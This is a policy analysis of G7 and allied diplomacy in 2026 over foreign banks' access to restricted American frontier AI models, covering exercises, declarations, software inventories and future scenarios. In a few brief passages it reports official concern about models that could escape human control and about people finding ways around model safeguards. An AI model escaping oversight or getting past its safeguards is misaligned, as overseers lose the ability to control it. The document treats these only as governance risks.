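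A discussion like this can reveal an outdated contact list or a legal obstacle to sharing information. It can also show whether rules written for one severe incident still work when twelve flaws arrive together. The facilitator decides how fast the forty banks install the patches, so the discussion can't test that. The G7 might learn a little more by including private banks, whose engineers could object if the assumptions were too optimistic.

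Such an exercise also cannot settle who may use the strongest models. The planners could add an event in which Washington orders an AI company to cut off the foreign banks using its model to search the payment software. The participants would then learn which banks have a tested substitute and whether anyone knows whom to call at the US Commerce Department. However, the American participants would come from the Treasury and the financial regulators. Commerce issued its June directive without an interagency review, so a Treasury official could not reliably predict what Commerce would do.

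The planners might also overlook differences in banks' access to AI models. If they assume that every bank has the same tools, the Paris bank will appear to find its flaws as quickly as JPMorganChase. Running the exercise twice, with and without the strongest model, would not measure the effect of access, because the planners would have to invent the repair times for both versions. To measure it, authorities would need a drill in which banks search their own code with different models, which the banks could do only if they had access to those models. Katayama did not mention any plan to include access in the exercises.

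### The digital ministers' statement of 20 October

Five days after the Bangkok agreement, the G7's digital ministers met online. Their discussion of AI went beyond finance to models that behave in unintended ways and could escape human control, and to people who misuse models for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. France published a chair's statement afterwards. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), an article by the editor of a Japanese news site, describes the statement in detail from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

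France wrote in the statement that G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks of frontier models and incidents involving them. The ministers also discussed measures developers could take before and after releasing a model. Jiji Press reported that they discussed reporting and responding quickly when attackers use advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk.

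Rapid incident reporting would be new for the G7. Under the Hiroshima framework, developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks, and 31 organisations had done so in the round published on 2 October, up from 19 in April 2025. Those reports can help a bank choose a supplier, but the bank can't rely on them to learn quickly that someone has found a way around a model's safeguards. A developer or an authority would have to send that warning within hours, and G7 members would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who receives the report. The accounts of the October meeting mention no such rules.

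France's statement also raised the possibility of a dedicated high-level group, which the ministers considered only as one option. It would coordinate the G7's different tracks, including when a serious and fast-moving AI problem affects several sectors. The work is now divided among four groups: the digital and technology working group, the Cybersecurity Working Group, the CEG and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track. The need for a coordinating group is clear from the June directive, which affected banks, technology companies and relations between allies within a day.

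### Why a chair's statement is weaker

The G7 digital ministers' May declaration is not legally binding, but each government accepted its wording, which includes "We committed to a comprehensive and responsible approach". A French official, for example, can quote that sentence to an American one and ask what the United States has done about it.

France could not use its October statement in this way because it was writing on its own behalf as chair. In places, it wrote that the French presidency "recognised" a point or that members "were able to consider" several measures. The United States can therefore accept that the discussion took place and still deny that it agreed to anything. The United States will also hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and has not committed to putting the high-level group on the agenda.

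The G20 chair's statement from Asheville has stronger backing than France's, though France's has more useful ideas on AI. A joint statement needs unanimous support in principle, as Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026) explains, and at Asheville only China withheld it. The American hosts added a footnote stating that every other member present had agreed to the text and listing the paragraphs to which China objected. The footnote therefore shows that all members present, including China, accepted the passage on AI risks, though that passage contains little.

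### An inventory for AI software

In mid-May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance that banks could use straight away. It sets out the minimum contents, in seven groups, of a software bill of materials for AI, which is an inventory of a product's parts. The cyber security agencies of all seven countries, including America's CISA, issued the guidance together with the European Commission.

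| Group | What the supplier records | How a bank could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the inventory, when and with what tool | To see whether it is out of date |
| System | The product's components and how data moves between them | To find out which outside services receive its data |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer, licence and known limits | To find every product that contains a faulty model |
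| Datasets | Where the data came from and how sensitive it is | To check whether a product relied on data that someone has tampered with |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software and hardware | To find products that use a vulnerable code library |
| Security | Protections, certificates and links to known vulnerabilities | To decide what to patch or switch off |
| Performance | Security measurements, outages and time taken to resolve incidents | To compare suppliers |

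Suppose researchers announce a vulnerability in a code library that many AI products use. With inventories, the Paris bank can search for the library's name and list the affected products the same morning, instead of writing to all of its software suppliers and waiting. Inventories would help any bank, with or without access to Mythos, and would make Katayama's order of repairs easier to apply.

The inventory is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that it does little unless companies connect it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities. The agencies considered but decided against an entry on how much an AI system can decide for itself, which would help a bank judge the damage if attackers took over an AI agent. In July, CISA and agencies from other countries, including some outside the G7, updated their general guidance on software inventories. The guidance also covers AI software and encourages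 organisations to request inventories from their suppliers, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). A large bank can refuse to buy a product that comes without an inventory, but a small bank may have to accept what the supplier offers.

Hosted services are harder to record in an inventory than models that a bank runs itself. One entry under models is a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A bank that downloads an open-weight model can calculate the hash and confirm that it has the right version. It cannot do this for a hosted model because it never receives the file. Anyone who prepares an inventory without the file has to mark the hash as unknown.

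The list has no entry for whether a supplier or a government can withdraw the service. But the agencies left it open to additions, so supervisors could ask banks to record which country's government can order a shutdown and which substitute the bank has tested.

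## November 2026 onward: which forums could agree on shared access rules

By November 2026 the G7's financial authorities had agreed to hold joint exercises simulating AI attacks, but the Paris bank still had no published way to apply for access to the strongest American models. Governments would need a forum in which to negotiate an application process. Between 9 and 15 November, groups of governments concluded three texts on AI, only one of which was accepted by all seven G7 countries.

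### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants to decide who uses the strongest American models and wants allies to help keep advanced AI from China, but it does not want an international body to have a say in either. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

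The administration prefers Pax Silica, a group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing that AI needs. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who started it, told the Financial Times that bodies like the G7 and G20 were badly suited to building networks for AI innovation, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The administration probably also prefers Pax Silica because the United States leads it, whereas any G7 member can keep a sentence out of a joint statement.

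France wants access to American models and wants developers everywhere to accept outside testing. On 9 November Macron listed three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). He also wants French and European alternatives to American models.

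The EU presents its request for access as a fair exchange. Von der Leyen told the Évian lunch that Europeans and Americans "use each other's trusted technology", Stargardter reported. She did not suggest relaxing EU law in return, and the Commission has proposed new laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries and reduce reliance on American companies. Washington may still raise the subject of relaxing EU law. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the EU already has an AI Act.

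Japan works with both sides, in keeping with finance minister Katayama's hope of being a bridge. In April, Takaichi and Macron agreed to promote international governance in line with the Hiroshima process and called on companies to cooperate on a wider variety of models, especially multilingual ones, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Macron also backed her plan to host an AI summit. In November, Takaichi asked for more exchanges between countries on assessing risk but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. That position lets Japan agree both with governments that prefer voluntary testing and with those that legislate.

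Canada wants middle powers to have a choice. On 12 June, the day of the directive, Carney and Macron announced an agreement on protecting shared information. In Paris that day, Carney said the idea of middle powers uniting against "hegemons" was "gaining real traction", according to Gowling's *Carney says his middle-powers doctrine is 'gaining real traction'* (2026). In September he urged the United States, China, France and Canada to join forces on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*, though few in Washington would have included China.

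That month Canada was also one of 20 countries that issued a statement at the UN asking members to explore an international institution that would set standards, allow verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Carney had separately talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, Karadeglija reported. He chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, and the name suggests that he has it in mind as a model. A board like the FSB could include China and agree on policies that each member applies at home. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more modest, pointing to domestic legislation when asked whether Canada was leading these efforts.

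Britain wants common testing standards and has a strong testing institute, the AI Security Institute. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to share the institute's expertise and said AI would be at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency.

In April, the Bundesbank's president asked for all banks to have access to Mythos. Germany also signed the UN statement with Canada and in June joined Pax Silica, which its ambassador called a strong signal of cooperation. Italy appears to have said the least about access, though its foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, has called for common action against cyber threats to Western countries, according to Notizie.it.

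### The foreign ministers' text and the Paris Call

The G7's foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and issued a joint declaration on behalf of all seven countries and the EU's foreign policy chief, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026). American agreement was significant because the United States had declined three weeks earlier to join the other six in a text by the digital ministers.

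In the short passage on AI, as summarised in the Turkish news report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*, the ministers said that advanced AI offers scientific and economic opportunities, but that hostile states and other groups may use it for cyber attacks, for crime or to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wanted safe, human-centred AI development and stronger security and resilience in AI governance. The report mentions no commitment on testing, incident reporting or access. The seven governments can easily agree that their enemies should not have the best models, but agreeing on what they owe one another is harder.

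On 9 November, in the same city, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the leaders of Japan, Britain and Canada took part, as did the US Treasury secretary. Six of the ten governments present signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but Japan, Britain and the United States did not.

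Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reproduces the list of signers of the AI safety declaration from the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and only Canada and France are G7 members. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first signers, but the official list does not include it. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted commitments that the US government did not endorse.

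The companies promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limits and risks, to let qualified outsiders test them, and to have a way of shutting the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. Both promised better early warnings of serious cyber incidents and of people losing control of a model.

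The warnings would help the Paris bank, especially if they covered ways around a model's safeguards, but the shutdown promise could hurt it. If a developer shut down a model for good safety reasons, the bank could no longer use it to search its own code, and the published accounts do not mention notice to customers. Nobody can enforce these commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow up.

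### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, ten Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signers were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which prints the declaration.

Canada, France, Germany and Italy were not among the initial signatories. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but there seems to be no clear public confirmation that they did. Pax Silica itself has more members. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in June, and the Financial Times expected membership to reach 24 countries that week.

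The declaration mostly defines things. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if theft or transfer to hostile actors would give those actors a real military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signers. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. (The text says "super intelligence" throughout, because Trump signed an order renaming AI, as Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains* explains. A footnote allows signers to read it as "artificial intelligence".)

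A hosted model like Mythos 5 could plausibly count as a sensitive technology because it could give a hostile intelligence service an advantage. The signers also stress cooperation in enforcing each other's rules on such technologies. If Britain and Japan read the text that way, they might help Washington enforce its rules on who can use American models in London and Tokyo.

In return, at least on paper, they got opening lines that recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This comes closer to addressing the Paris bank's problem than anything the G7 has agreed, although the signers don't define access or promise it to anyone. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five. The proposed group on AI security and resilience is the most likely place for a discussion of who may use restricted models.

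The text doesn't name China, but Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) says it was written with China in mind and released days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "forming exclusive groupings", according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026).

Membership in Pax Silica does not protect an ally from American pressure. The Netherlands joined in June while its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against the Match Act, a bill that would let the United States restrict exports from other countries, including the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines by the Dutch company ASML. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) notes that joining did not settle the dispute. Similarly, a government's membership will get a British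 or Japanese bank a hearing, and perhaps a quicker one, but the US Commerce Department could still cut off the bank's access to a model.

### Comparing the forums

| Forum | Members | Is China a member? | Power to bind | Record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | No | None | Hiroshima code for developers (2023), the CEG's statement on AI (2025), planned tabletop exercises. Nothing on access |
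| FSB | Financial authorities of the G20 and a few other places | Yes | None, but members can apply its policies at home | Bailey's letter of August 2026, and a paper on how financial firms should adopt AI |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes | None | A brief passage on AI risks at Asheville, and a call by innovation ministers to avoid rules that hinder companies |
| OECD | Mostly rich democracies | No | It can adopt binding decisions, but its AI Principles are only a recommendation | AI Principles (2019), and collecting developers' reports under the Hiroshima process |
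| Pax Silica | The United States and about two dozen partners | No | None | Declarations on supply chains and on AI policy, with a mention of access |
| EU–US technology talks | The European Commission and the US government | No | None, but each side can change its own rules | The Trade and Technology Council met six times from 2021 to 2024 and worked on shared AI terms |
| UN | Almost every country | Yes | The Security Council can bind members, and the General Assembly mostly cannot | The Global Digital Compact (2024), and the 20-country proposal for an AI institution |

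Because China belongs to the G20 and the FSB, governments can hardly use either to negotiate rules meant to keep a model from Chinese military intelligence. Some FSB members already avoid discussing cyber security there. But if the danger comes from an open-weight model that a Chinese company publishes, such as GLM-5.3, the G7 and Pax Silica can only object, because China is in neither. Governments therefore need different forums to agree on access among allies and on limits to what anyone may publish.

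Forums that include China have so far agreed only on very general aims. In February 2026 the United States, the EU, Britain, China, Russia and Iran all signed a non-binding declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi, according to MeriTalk. Its seven "pillars" include secure and trusted AI, economic growth and AI for science, which few governments would be likely to oppose.

European financial officials still talk to their Chinese counterparts. On 23 November China's deputy finance minister, Liao Min, discussed G20 cooperation with the European Commission's economics chief in Beijing, and China's central bank governor met a member of the ECB's board, according to Global Times (2026). The accounts don't mention the cyber risks of AI, but officials could use these contacts if a flaw in shared software threatened banks in both Shanghai and Frankfurt.

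The G7's lack of binding power matters less for a rule on access, because the American authorities are the ones restricting the models and only their government needs to act. If the United States agreed at a G7 dinner to treat French banks like American ones, and then did so, a treaty would be unnecessary.

Which American department takes part matters more. The State Department runs Pax Silica, and the Treasury represents the United States in the finance track, but the Commerce Department issued the June directive without consulting other departments. A promise from Helberg or Bessent therefore depends on Commerce's willingness to honour it, and allies would do well to ask for Lutnick's signature too. The trusted partners talks at Évian had the advantage that Lutnick was the main American participant.

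### Why finance officials find agreement easier

The finance track agreed on tabletop exercises within a few months of the alarm over Mythos. G7 leaders discussed trusted partners in June but had published no terms by early December. Finance officials moved faster partly because they had an easier subject.

If the Bank of Japan learns how to warn the Bank of England faster, both countries are safer and neither gives anything up. Sharing a restricted model, however, makes a leak slightly more likely with each new foreign user, and American banks bear part of that risk. Computing power is also limited, and in April officials reportedly worried that wider use of Mythos would slow the government's own work. An American president might have to explain to voters why a foreign bank got a tool that their local savings bank did not, a political risk that tabletop exercises don't carry.

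Finance officials also mostly promise things they control. The Banque de France can send staff to an exercise and tell a French bank to improve its backups, but it cannot instruct Anthropic. Leaders have wider powers, but they negotiate AI alongside Ukraine, critical minerals and shipping through Hormuz, so a government can withhold agreement on one subject to get what it wants on another.

The finance track might not be able to settle access even if leaders handed it the issue. The ministers reach agreement partly because they have left the subject out of their communiqués. The closest they have come to settling it is Bessent's private talks with Katayama, which had still not brought Mythos to Japan's banks by early July.

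Finance officials could still do some of the groundwork. US officials worry about who would use a model inside a foreign bank. Supervisors already inspect how banks control their staff and systems, so the CEG could write common conditions covering which employees may use a restricted model, what records the bank keeps, and how it isolates the model from live payments. The Banque de France could then certify that the Paris bank meets them. The Commerce Department might ignore the certificate, but it could no longer claim to have no information about the bank.

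Small groups may make more progress on shared access rules than the full G7. Mahli (2026) observes that much of the work at Évian happened in bilateral contacts and informal sessions alongside the negotiated texts, and suggests that the G7 is becoming a place where flexible coalitions form. The trusted partners idea fits this pattern, since it came up on the sidelines of the summit.

### How often the G7 keeps its digital promises

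Even if the G7 agreed on access rules, a bank would want to know whether members comply. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, directed by John Kirton, has tried to measure compliance for many years. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports 74 percent compliance with G7 commitments on AI and quantum computing, with the United States near the middle at 76 percent. For the digital commitments from the 2025 Kananaskis summit in Canada, average compliance was 91 percent and the United States scored 84 percent.

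The percentages do not mean that members kept 91 out of 100 promises. The group selects some of the commitments from each summit, and its analysts look at what each member did about them before the next one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group averages the scores, adds one and divides by two to get a percentage:

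$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{average score} + 1}{2} \times 100$$

A country that did half of what it promised on every subject would therefore score 50 percent, as would one that fully kept half of its promises and broke the rest. The 91 percent for Kananaskis corresponds to an average of +0.82, which could come from 82 full marks, 18 partial ones and no failures in 100 scores. The 74 percent corresponds to +0.48, which could come from 60 full marks, 28 partial ones and 12 failures.

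These are good results, but the promises were fairly easy to keep. According to Shamir and Khullar's *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025), the leaders' main plans for AI at Kananaskis were a scheme to speed up its use in government and a roadmap to help small firms adopt it. Most members wanted to do these things anyway. The scoring can't show whether a government acted because of the G7 or would have acted regardless, and it doesn't measure whether the action did any good.

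Vague wording also makes compliance easier. At Évian the leaders asked the CEG to improve information sharing "as appropriate". A member that shares one report a year could argue that this was appropriate, and an analyst would struggle to give it a −1. A promise to give allied customers 30 days' notice before restricting a model would be a much harder test, given that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June.

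Another member of the group, Raphaël Bitter, assessed the Évian summit in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Digital subjects accounted for 47 percent of the commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Évian. Bitter attributes the drop mainly to the large total number of commitments and to crises elsewhere. Bitter thinks Évian more than made up for it in substance, citing the session with AI executives, the leaders' support for common ways of assessing AI models, and the reported trusted partner programme.

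That seems generous, because five months after the summit the partner programme still had no published terms, and the leaders had passed the detailed work on frontier AI to officials. Bitter is more convincing about what the other members wanted. The guests at the executives' lunch included the head of an AI company from every G7 country, which Bitter takes as a sign that none of the others wants to depend on the United States. They mean to pursue both cooperation and independence, and Bitter leaves open whether they can keep doing so.

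### Canadian and European plans for their own AI

Technological independence would be expensive for Europe. At an informal meeting in Dublin late in the year, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, with Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as guests, according to The Brussels Times. Von der Leyen said that Europe was mobilising around €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. She also said that Europe needs to invest €500 billion or more for "tech sovereignty". The gigafactory money is about 6 percent of €500 billion, and the Commission still has to propose how to finance the rest.

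Canada has invested in AI companies and researchers. Shortly before the federal budget in early November, Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, Global News reported. He had said Canada was not waiting for others to decide the future of AI "somewhere else". The government is also putting $150 million into researcher Yoshua Bengio's project to build safer AI.

Neither plan is likely to give the Paris bank a rival to the best American models soon. Computing centres take years to build, and American companies will keep improving their models. But the centres could be useful to banks even if no European model catches up. The Paris bank could run an open-weight model in one of them and search its code around the clock without sending any of it to a foreign provider. It would still depend on the United States for chips, because most of those in such centres come from American companies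 and the US government controls their export.

Mediapart's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* argues that by joining the American group, the EU confirmed its place as Washington's technological periphery, whatever its leaders say about sovereignty. The economist Benjamin Bürbaumer told the outlet that the United States wants to secure the whole chain, from raw materials to paying customers. The argument has some force, since American companies would be glad to have Europe as a captive market. But the text the EU signed is non-binding, and the EU can keep building gigafactories while attending the meetings. If it stayed away, it would have less influence over any partner list they produced.

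### The G20 summit, the 2027 presidencies and the new Congress

The next large meeting is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The leaders are unlikely to deal with access there, because China will attend and the United States, as host, kept the ministers' texts on AI short at Asheville.

The United States chairs the G7 in 2027, so the administration will set the agenda of the forum where allies most want to discuss American restrictions. It could announce a partner scheme as its own achievement or leave the subject off the agenda. It will also decide whether anybody follows up France's October idea of a high-level group on AI. Britain chairs the G20 that year, and Burnham can put AI near the top of its agenda. Common methods of testing models are probably the most he can achieve there, because China also has an interest in knowing what a model can do. EU leaders will return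 to AI on 5 February at Alden Biesen in Belgium.

A new Congress sits from January 2027, and Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Any bill not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of the Match Act and the Remote Access Security Act would have to start again. The Remote Access Security Act matters more to foreign banks because it would give Commerce clear power over software that people use remotely, the point on which Mayer Brown thought the June directive was weakest. A clear power could be better for the Paris bank than a doubtful one, since Commerce used the doubtful one anyway and a law could come with published criteria, notice and a right of appeal.

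The new majorities can also summon Lutnick and ask how the government chooses its partners, which several senators had already asked about by letter. They cannot easily legislate over Trump's objection, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. There is also little reason to expect a Democratic Congress to put foreign banks first, because its members will hear from American community banks and hospitals that also want access.

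### A written partner list

In the most orderly outcome, the American government would publish a list of partner countries, the models covered, the conditions for users and how much notice they would get before losing access. The Paris bank could then apply, perhaps through the French authorities, and make other plans if it were refused.

Japan and Britain would be the most likely first partners, because both signed the San Francisco Declaration and have official AI testing institutes. France and Canada signed the Paris Call instead, though it is too early to say whether the US government will treat them less favorably as a result.

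The clearest early sign would be a published rule from the Commerce Department, since its order caused the problem. Other signs would be terms of reference for the Pax Silica working group on security that mention access to models, or a foreign bank announcing that it got a restricted model on the same day as American banks. The State Department is already seeking to spend up to $50 million on a system for certifying shipments of AI goods, starting with Panama's ports, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026). A similar system for certifying users would be another strong sign.

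The list would also have to cover future models. By August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. If negotiators take a year to agree on terms for Mythos 5, criminals may be able to download an equally capable model before any foreign bank gets access.

### Case-by-case access

Individual agreements, such as OpenAI's in May to supply certain Japanese institutions in coordination with the American government, are roughly how access works now. They also look like the most probable outcome for 2027, since no government has to change its law and Washington keeps its bargaining power.

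The signs of case-by-case access would be separate deals with different dates and conditions, finance ministers raising particular banks' cases with Bessent, and a White House framework that is still unpublished in the spring. Countries with good relations in Washington would do reasonably well. A Paris bank might get a new model three months after its American competitors and never learn the reason for the delay, while a small bank in a small country might not ask for access at all.

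G7 officials could make this arrangement less arbitrary without a formal scheme by agreeing on one set of security conditions, one contact in each government, and a commitment that nobody will withdraw a service from an allied bank during an incident. The United States would give up little by making that last commitment, because it would rarely have a reason to break it.

### Separate blocs with their own models

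Allies might instead stop relying on American AI services for anything important. Europe would depend on Mistral and its own computing centres, Canada on Cohere, and banks everywhere on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. This would be expensive and would leave the banks with weaker tools than their American competitors for several years. Governments will probably not choose it voluntarily, but a second sudden shutdown could push them into it.

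Signs of this would include governments funding model training as well as computing centres, supervisors telling banks to keep a tested substitute outside American control, and allied governments refusing to help enforce American restrictions.

Separate models would do the most damage if governments also stopped sharing what the models found. Suppose Washington cuts off European users again, and a month later a European model finds a flaw in payment software that American banks also use. The French authorities would still have good reason to warn the Federal Reserve at once, since false payments in New York would soon reach Paris. If they hesitated or asked for something in return, the split would have damaged information sharing, the part of G7 cooperation that currently works best.
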